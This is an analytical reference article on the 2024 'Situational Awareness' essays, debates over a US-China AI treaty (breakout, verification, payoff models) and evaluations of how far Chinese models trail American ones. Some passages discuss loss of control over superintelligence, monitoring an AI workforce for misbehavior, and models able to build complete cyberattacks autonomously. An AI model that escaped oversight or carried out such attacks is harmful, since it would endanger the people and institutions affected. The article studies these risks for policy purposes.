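# The 2024 case against an AI treaty with China, and the alternatives proposed since

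## The 2024 essays and the terms of the dispute

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left the AI company OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about the future of AI and its effect on the balance of power between the United States and China. He expected machines to outdo people at almost all mental work by the end of the decade, and the two countries to race to build them. He gave one paragraph to the hope that they might sign a safety treaty instead. He called it "fanciful" because he thought that, until the United States had all but won, either side would gain too much by cheating. Other people have since proposed ways for the two countries to restrain each other, or themselves, before either has won.

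Aschenbrenner wrote as an insider, having spent the previous year on OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team's job, according to Fortune (2024), was to find ways of controlling AI more capable than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it until both resigned in May 2024. The reason for Aschenbrenner's departure is disputed. He says he was fired for raising security concerns to the board (Transformer, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). OpenAI also alleged that he had shared a document containing sensitive information, a charge he denies.

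He also had a financial interest in the forecasts, because he was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis when the essays came out. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) gives this as one reason to read the essays closely. The fund, which had invested with borrowed money, lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*), but that loss has no bearing on whether a treaty could hold.

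### What he forecast

Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2027. AGI here means AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. He got the date by extending trends, above all the trend in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. The compute behind leading models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends gave developers roughly ten times more effective compute each year, or ten thousand times more after four years. In his comparison, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, and he expected another jump of that size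 by 2027.

The argument depends more on the step after AGI. AI research is work that people do at a computer, so a company with AGI could set many copies of it to designing the next AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for very fast AI progress once AI systems do AI research themselves. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading lab when he wrote. He estimated that research would speed up only tenfold, because researchers need compute for their experiments and the supply of chips would not grow to match the new workforce. That would still fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He allowed that the last parts of the job might take another year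 or two to automate, which would put the tenfold pace in 2028.

At the far end of this process is superintelligence: AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He expected it by 2030. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, so the phrase in an American official text may mean nothing so extreme.)

Aschenbrenner did not believe Washington would leave such a technology to start-ups. *Situational Awareness* forecast, in its chapter "IV. The Project", that the US government would be running an AGI project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. He doubted it would look like outright nationalization. The leading companies might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture under defense contracts. Congress might appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers might move to a secure site. He offered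 this mainly as a prediction, though he also called it the only sane option.

The government project he forecast has not happened so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a tally on a personal website, compared the essays with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or looked on track. The political ones mostly had not: the labs had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. His dates run to 2028, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But the lack of political progress is awkward for his wider plan, which relied on the government project to protect the American lead and to decide when to give up some of it for safety.

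### Where China enters

In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models to be, at best, as good as those of second-tier American labs. He still expected China to compete once its leaders took AGI seriously. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the contest with China, he argued that it could do so by building more than the United States and stealing whatever else it needed. He pointed out that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he expected power to limit the largest computing clusters before chips did.

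Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of two kinds of secret. Algorithmic secrets are the methods behind a model, and he thought a lab employee could pass on many of them in an hour's conversation. Model weights are the numbers a model ends up with after training, which the research organization RAND defines as the learnable parameters that encode its core capabilities. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model without having paid to develop it. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he was most troubled by the possibility that China would steal the weights just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion at once, even from far behind, and the American lead would vanish.

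In this dispute, a lead is the number of months or years by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's. A lead is decisive if it is so large that the rival can no longer catch up or resist militarily. Aschenbrenner thought that a couple of years would certainly be decisive, and that a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion, because whoever had superintelligence first could do decades of weapons research before the other side had begun.

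### What a race does to alignment

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The main method in 2024 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs and training reinforces the behavior they rated well. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In the section *IIIc. Superalignment* of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives the example of an AI that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater could not tell whether the code hides a security hole. Superalignment is the alignment of systems much smarter than the people overseeing them, and in 2024 nobody had a method for it.

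Aschenbrenner was still optimistic about this, and had argued against pausing AI. He thought researchers could muddle through in two stages. First, they would align systems somewhat smarter than themselves, using a mixture of partial techniques. He had worked on one of these techniques at OpenAI, in experiments where a small model supervised a larger one (such as GPT-2 supervising GPT-4) as a stand-in for people supervising smarter AI. The larger model's performance closed some of the gap between the two models' abilities, but far from all of it. Then millions of these somewhat-superhuman systems would do the alignment research for their successors.

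The plan requires a lot of compute and time, both of which a racing developer is short of. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to be ready to commit a large share of their compute to alignment research, which would leave less for research on more capable models. Monitoring the AI workforce for misbehavior might take as many additional chips as running it. He also thought it might be necessary to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that the next system would be safe.

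By his own numbers, a six-month pause would leave a developer with a two-year lead still eighteen months ahead, but would put one with a two-month lead four months behind. At ten times the normal pace, four months is worth more than three years of ordinary progress. If the first to superintelligence wins everything, the developer with the shorter lead will not stop, however worrying its test results are.

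A developer that wrongly believes its lead is only two months will cut the same corners as one whose lead really is that short, so what each side knows about the other matters nearly as much as the actual gap. Pressure to cut corners can also come from Western competitors. When Leike resigned, he complained of commercial pressure at OpenAI, where Fortune quoted him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Aschenbrenner himself expected competition to push Western companies to race through an intelligence explosion, and thought they would have to coordinate before any of them could use the lead to work on safety.

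The time available also depends on when AGI arrives. Kannegieter thought 2027 was much too early, arguing that models could not reason, invented facts, and would run short of good training data. Models can now do much of what Kannegieter said they could not. The political criticism has held up better. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe the contest is existential and will end within a few years can rationalize almost anything, whereas an extra decade would allow time for alignment research and for building trust between governments. On this view, policymakers who act on a forecast of imminent AGI help bring about the race it describes.

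### Four ideas from nuclear arms control

Both Aschenbrenner and his opponents reason by analogy with nuclear weapons, and they lean on four concepts in particular.

**Verification** is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Neither had to take the other's word for it, because each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles. American inspectors also kept a permanent post outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors kept one outside a plant in Utah.

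**Breakout** means leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, and winning before the others can respond. *Situational Awareness* gives the example of a world that has abolished nuclear weapons. A state that secretly built a few could dictate to all the others, so each state would have a reason to try, both to gain that power and out of fear that another state was already trying.

**Mutual assured destruction** is the condition in which each of two enemies could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither gains by attacking. The superpowers cut their arsenals substantially from the 1980s on but still had thousands of warheads each. A few hundred extra warheads could not have saved a cheater from retaliation, so the agreements could survive some uncertainty about how many each side had. Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty rests on the claim that the situation with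 AI is more like a world with no warheads than one with thousands.

A **nonproliferation regime** is an arrangement of rules, inspections and rewards that keeps a weapon from spreading to countries that lack it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their facilities, in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner wanted something similar for superintelligence. Countries that joined would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. In return, the United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

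This last idea differs from the treaty he rejected. Arms control of the 1987 kind binds two rivals of comparable strength. A nonproliferation regime is a bargain between countries that have the weapon and countries that don't, and in his version America offers it to China only once China has clearly lost the race. Aschenbrenner therefore objected to signing an agreement while the outcome was still open, but not to international agreements on AI as such.

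### The proposals since 2024

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. During 2025 researchers at Oxford and elsewhere set out methods for verifying an agreement on AI, many of which depend on tracking chips. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI, published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. In 2026, when AI came up at summits between Washington and Beijing, there were proposals for pacing, or deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development across companies or countries.

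## Why the Situational Awareness essays rejected a treaty with China

Every one of these proposals is open to an objection that Aschenbrenner raised in a paragraph and a footnote of "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of Situational Awareness on the contest with China. He argued that a lead of a few months in superintelligence might be enough to win militarily. A government worried enough about AI to want a safety treaty would also have noticed this, so each side would have a reason to sign the treaty and race in secret, and would suspect the other of doing the same. He concluded that any agreement made during a close race would be "extremely unstable".

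Leopold Aschenbrenner hedged his rejection of a treaty more than the word "fanciful" suggests. He was writing about "the early phase around superintelligence", and he thought a good enough agreement was unlikely but possible. His argument is still serious because it doesn't assume bad faith. Two governments that both dread an AI disaster could still wreck a treaty solely because they fear each other.

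### How a short lead could win a war

Aschenbrenner bases his military argument on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. He gives the coalition's losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this difference to technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, such as smart bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. He argues that a country with a billion superhuman AI researchers could do decades of weapons research in a few years, so a rival one to three years behind in AI could find itself in Iraq's position.

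Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear missiles, but Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to defeat those too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage the warheads, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thought a country with a couple of years' lead could disarm a nuclear rival without suffering significant casualties.

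Aschenbrenner gave less support for the claim that a lead of months would be decisive. He suggested that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with swarms of small drones, even before they were widely deployed. Yet the case against a treaty depends on months being enough, because a country that cheated from a level start would probably gain only months before the other side noticed and followed.

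Some specialists doubt that even a long lead would neutralize a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a deterrent and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Fearon alongside others who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. An attacker would also have to trust untried weapons to work almost perfectly the first time, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

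Aschenbrenner's argument can withstand much of this criticism. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quicker to attack. Likewise, if leaders in Washington and Beijing believe that a lead of a few months would be decisive, that belief will shape how they treat a treaty, even if it is wrong. Convincingly refuting it would make a treaty easier to keep, but would also undermine much of Aschenbrenner's own plan, which relies on a lead of about two years to give America the power to set terms.

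### Stable and unstable disarmament

In a footnote to the treaty paragraph, Aschenbrenner explains what he meant by "unstable". The thousands of warheads left after the cuts of the 1980s made cheating pointless and protected both superpowers from a rogue state with a few bombs. He thought disarmament loses this margin of safety when arsenals become very small or technology is changing quickly, because a crash program can then put a treaty-breaker far ahead before anyone responds. An agreement not to build superintelligence would meet both conditions, because nobody would have any and the technology would be moving faster than weapons technology ever has.

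Aschenbrenner argued that arms limits after the First World War, such as the Washington Naval Treaty, made matters less stable, and he linked to a paper of case studies in support. In that 1922 treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the tonnage of their battleships, with Japan allowed three tons for every five in the American and British fleets.

The Washington Naval Treaty fits Aschenbrenner's theory only in part. Navies did shift their effort into cruisers, which the treaty had not limited in number, and aircraft were changing naval warfare while it was in force. But the treaty limited battleships for more than a decade, and it ended with an open withdrawal rather than a breakout, since Japan gave formal notice in 1934, two years before it was free to build what it liked. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so a cheater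 could not have won before the others reacted. Aschenbrenner could answer that the decisive work on AI might take months and happen inside a data center. In that case his argument depends on how much of that work outsiders could see, which the history of the naval treaty does little to show.

He also asked how the climate treaties had gone, and called climate a "dramatically easier problem". It is easier in one respect, because a country that cheats on its emissions saves some money but doesn't gain the power to dictate to everyone else. In other respects climate is harder, since it involves nearly 200 governments and fuels that run whole economies, while frontier AI involves a handful of companies, mostly in two countries. The record on climate is a good reason to doubt that governments will make large sacrifices for a shared benefit, but it has little bearing on breakout.

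### The deal after victory

In place of a treaty, Aschenbrenner wanted an alliance of democracies to get about two years ahead and then use part of that lead for safety, including the six-month delay and the extra compute for alignment. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China the nonproliferation bargain, including a promise not to interfere in its affairs. He thought China would agree because it would know it could not win.

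He acknowledged that getting there would be dangerous. In another footnote, he wrote that there would be a limited window before the leader's advantage became permanent, creating "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters". Others have since tried to base a deterrence strategy on this incentive. He expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start. He also noted that his date for AGI, about 2027, matched the year by which some analysts thought China would be ready to invade Taiwan, and said there was a real chance of a world war at the same time. The deal was partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attack by China.

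But China would receive the offer only after learning that it had lost, and by then its leaders would have had months or years to consider an attack. Rendall and colleagues complain that Aschenbrenner never explained how the United States would reach superintelligence without a preventive war, or how it would then either intimidate Beijing into accepting the terms or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

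Aschenbrenner's whole objection to a treaty is that agreements fail when one side can break them and win. The promise not to interfere has the same weakness, because after winning, the United States could break it and nothing in his plan would prevent that. His account of the stakes would not reassure a Chinese reader either. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he said the contest would settle, among other things, "whether the CCP survives".

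The closest precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, because it wanted America to give up its bombs first, and tested its own in 1949. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that a few early atomic bombs were not a decisive lead, and that a country facing certain defeat has to take whatever promise it can get. But this assumes a lead so large and obvious that China would not risk an attack, which is hard to count on when he also forecasts strong incentives for a first strike.

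### When cheating pays

The argument from breakout can be written as an inequality, which is this reference's own illustration and does not come from Aschenbrenner. Call it the compliance condition. A state keeps an agreement if

R ≥ (1 − d)W − dL

Here R is the value to the state of mutual restraint, W is the value of a successful breakout, L is the cost of being caught in time, and d is the chance of that. The right-hand side is what cheating is worth on average. Solving for d shows how good detection has to be:

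d ≥ (W − R) / (W + L)

If W is 100 and R and L are 20 each, the state complies only if d is at least 80/120, or about 0.67. Inspectors would have to catch two out of every three secret projects early enough for the other side to respond. Raising the penalty, L, to 60 would lower the required d to 0.5. If spying and countermeasures instead cut the prize, W, to 50, with L still at 20, d would need to be only about 0.43. The numbers are arbitrary, but they help explain Aschenbrenner's claim. He thought W was enormous and that a cheater might need only months to win it, which leaves very little time to catch one.

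The formula assumes that the other side is complying. Aschenbrenner also worried about the fear that it is cheating, which raises the required d. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is already cheating. Suppose also that its payoff is -100 if it loses to an undetected cheat, and zero if it catches the rival in time or if both are racing in secret. The required d then rises from 0.67 to about 0.75, or to about 0.82 if the state thinks the chance is 50%.

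The increase is fairly small because both sides have equally good inspectors in the calculation, so a state that submits to inspection is also protected by it. But a state that sees a 30% chance that its rival will cheat, and expects its own inspectors to find nothing, would do better to cheat even if it were certain to be caught. A state's confidence that it can see what its rival is doing therefore matters as much as its fear of being caught.

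### "The Manhattan Trap"

The calculation so far treats a successful breakout as pure gain and ignores the risk that the winner loses control of what it has built. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that people who favor racing make a similar mistake. Their title alludes to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a program modeled on that project to acquire AGI.

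Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing and try to show that they weigh against it. They assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that if the country that is behind can steal the leader's research, it keeps pace, and the leader has gained little. If it can't, it faces the loss of its nuclear deterrent, and a limited attack on data centers or chip factories may look less dangerous than waiting.

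They see three ways the leader might avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might keep its project secret, which they consider unlikely given the construction, power and staff involved. Or the rival might not attack because it expects to win, but that would happen only in a race too close to leave anyone time for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a lead long enough to spend on alignment would also give China time to see that it is losing.

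His best reply is that Chinese leaders might take AI seriously enough to compete but not seriously enough to bomb a nuclear-armed country over it. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose his plan, give several reasons to expect this. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over work that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that an intelligence explosion visibly under way in the other country would make an attack much more likely. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to military force, though this is weak evidence because the players' decisions put no lives at risk.

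Katzke and Futerman's other objection to racing is that it would make a coup in the winning country far easier, because the few people in charge of a superintelligence that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat any domestic opponent. Aschenbrenner wanted to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the Constitution. Katzke and Futerman doubt that constitutional checks could bind anyone with so much power, especially after a project run quickly and in secret. Aschenbrenner could answer that he would still trust an American government under strain more than the Chinese Communist Party. Even if the danger is real, it may not make a treaty much more likely, because the officials who would decide whether to race are among the people who stand to gain the power.

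Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their made-up example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which doesn't fit the game they describe.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Verification that is far from perfect could therefore give each country enough confidence to hold back.

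The result depends heavily on the 2. If racing alone were worth 12 instead, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner plainly thought that sole possession of superintelligence was worth more than a truce, but he did not work out the payoffs, and neither side can measure them.

### What the risk of losing control does to the prize

The disagreement depends largely on how likely a breakout is to end in disaster for the country that attempts it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the exact probability, but argue that Aschenbrenner's premises imply a higher one. An AI system can overpower every rival only if its abilities grow too fast for other countries to match, and growth that fast also leaves researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still work.

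If a breakout has a 30% chance of ending in loss of control, and the state values that outcome at −100, the value of a breakout falls from 100 to 40 (0.7 × 100 minus 0.3 × 100). The d required by the compliance condition then falls from two thirds to one third. The table keeps R and L at 20.

| Chance that a breakout ends in loss of control | Value of a breakout (W) | Detection needed (d) |
|---|---|---|
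| 0% | 100 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 70 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 40 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the state gains no more from a breakout than from restraint, so it has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching.

This exposes a gap in the step about alarmed governments. Aschenbrenner reasoned that leaders who grasp the danger of superintelligence will also grasp the size of the prize, but the danger makes the prize worth less. He was optimistic about alignment, so for him the reduction was slight, and his rejection of a treaty depends partly on that optimism. Someone who thinks a hurried intelligence explosion would probably go wrong can accept the rest of his argument and still expect a treaty to hold with fairly modest inspections.

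His position has two good defenses. First, leaders may not calculate the risks this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. Second, holding back does not remove the danger if the rival goes ahead anyway.

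Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of the second problem. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it because that is the smaller risk. For restraint to become the safer choice, an agreement would have to lower their estimate of the chance that China builds it to below 10%.

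A formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers some support to each camp. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both countries, while a winner that paused has none. The four variables are the gap between the two states, how much of the prize goes to the winner, how bad loss of control would be, and how uncertain the technology is.

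For two equal rivals in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both states race unless they consider loss of control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above that range, each state pauses even if the other races. The table assumes that disaster is only as bad as victory is good, and at that valuation the model supports Aschenbrenner's position. The model does not include inspectors, and the table likewise shows that when d is zero, a 15% risk is not enough to stop a breakout.

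Under some conditions in the model, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the country behind races to overtake it. A catastrophe would be just as bad for the second country, but that country has more to gain from speed because it would probably lose if it paused too. This would make a treaty hard to maintain, but it would cause the same problem for Aschenbrenner's six-month delay, unless the leader was too far ahead for the other country to catch up in six months.

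Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model has only one round and treats each country as a single decision-maker. They believe that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move the world toward restraint, but their evidence is thin. They cite opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety summits that began in 2023, and their list of government actions includes an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason for some caution about their reading of the trend, though it does not affect the algebra.

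### Whether the essays helped to create the race

Other critics object to how the essays persuade readers. Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when people with authority present an issue as a threat to survival and so win acceptance for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Mutual restraint looks like self-defense if leaders see superintelligence as a threat to all of humanity, but like surrender if they see it as a weapon that China might get first. Aschenbrenner took the second view, writing that superintelligence "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

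The critics say this helps to bring about the world it describes, much as Kannegieter said of forecasts of imminent AGI. Talk of a race for survival makes each side value a breakout more and fear more that the other has already started one. It may also make it harder to use a lead to pause, because officials who have obtained money and secrecy by warning of defeat are unlikely to announce that they are far enough ahead to stop for six months. The Manhattan Project carried on after the Allies had learned that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" although the United States was ahead. Rendall and colleagues have a similar doubt about the present administration, which seeks "global AI dominance" but, in their view, has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

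It is much harder to show that the essays themselves had this effect. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics thought Aschenbrenner's ideas were not especially new, only well packaged and well timed. The commission called for a Manhattan Project five months after the essays appeared, but Katzke and Futerman found in December 2024 that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. Washington wanted a general lead in technology, which is an older and broader aim. It has since let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with a race for survival. The rhetoric has certainly reached the president, though, as Rendall and colleagues quote Trump proclaiming, in capitals, that whoever wins AI wins.

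Whether the charge matters depends partly on what China would have done without the essays. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem to be racing toward superintelligence, at least in public, and that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They fear that American talk could push China into a race. Those who disagree point to the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. That is a company's plan, not a government's, but Aschenbrenner never claimed that Beijing was already racing in 2024. He predicted that it would start once AI became impressive enough, with or without his essays. If he was right, silence would have left the United States less time to prepare. But his essays gave Chinese planners a reason to start if they would not otherwise have done so.

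### His view since 2024

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have withdrawn the argument. He sent his investors a 167-page letter on 24 November 2026, and *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still believes superintelligence is close. Coverage of the letter has focused on his forecasts and his fund's losses, not on arms control. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article for the Chinese company Tencent, reports that he expects 2027 to bring between two and six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a middle estimate of about three.

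Faster progress would strengthen the essays' objection to a treaty. At three times the 2024 pace, a two-month lead would be worth as much as a six-month lead was then, and a country that broke an agreement would gain three times as much from each month it went undetected.

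## How large the American lead has been since 2024

Aschenbrenner's alternative to a treaty depended on the United States being about two years ahead of China, so that it could spend part of the lead on safety. Tests of American and Chinese models put the lead at roughly four to eight months for most of 2025 and 2026, which is well short of two years but longer than the two months that would leave no time for safety.

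The quality of each country's best model is only part of the comparison. American companies have much more compute than Chinese ones, which would matter more if AI took over AI research. But China could steal American companies' secrets, and Chinese companies can copy the models that American companies sell access to. Theft and copying could shrink the lead much faster than ordinary competition.

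### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

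The scores are imprecise. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, the same as a Google model from the end of March, which implies a lag of eight months. But Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from about 141 to 147. The top of that range is about level with OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the bottom is slightly below o1, from December 2024. The true lag could therefore be from seven and a half months to almost a year, even if the American scores were exact.

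Converting a gap in points into months adds more uncertainty. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on the same index. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Part of the difference is probably due to a lenient rule that counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in as few as 5% of resampled results.

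The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does its own testing. It uses a statistical method designed for school exams, which gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is then

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit the results, then finds the American model closest in ability. By this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only about two months behind.

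CAISI's estimate is the more believable of the two because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers could not have trained on the tests it keeps private. The size of the measured gap depends greatly on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of mathematics problems, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, and its result depends heavily on a few difficult tests, but those tests resemble an AI researcher's work more than mathematics contests do.

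Easy tests also help explain why some reports describe the two countries as almost level. Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the top models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was down to around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. These are differences in scores, and a percentage point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. When both countries' models get nearly everything right, their scores will be close however long the second country took to catch up.

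### Kimi K3 and the cyber gap

The most serious challenge to a stable American lead came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a program that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American officials had until then been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

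A week later, British and American government testers published a less flattering result in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. It never turned one into complete control of the target, while the best models did so about half the time. The testers looked only at cyber skills, so Kimi K3 could have been closer to the frontier in other work. But *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* points out that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend, which suggests that China was keeping pace rather than suddenly catching up.

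The gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed, however. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, was only four to seven months behind. It did best on short, narrow tasks and worse on long ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly found that the model matched an American one from February on cyber skills and one from the previous December overall.

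Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, alarmed Congress. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, much as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited this finding in a November joint report with the House's committee on China, which rejected the assumption that Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a wider set of tests. Barry's estimate is a better guide to the lead, because Fasano and colleagues compared the two models on a single skill and work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Their finding may still matter more to a bank that has to defend itself.

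| Source | Chinese or open-weight models tested | Skills | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023–2025 | General | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Most of these figures describe the gap on the day a strong Chinese model came out, when the gap is smallest. It then grows until the next Chinese release. Testers also know little about companies' unreleased models, and an intelligence explosion would begin with those models, inside a company.

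Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much of the American lead the public figures might leave out. Anthropic let only selected organizations use it, but CAISI tested it alongside GLM-5.2. On the Chrome flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, the best generally available American model 41%, and GLM-5.2 21%. But on PortBench, Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. So unreleased models probably make the American lead longer than it looks, by an amount that varies by skill. Chinese companies might also start holding models back. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

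### Compute and chips

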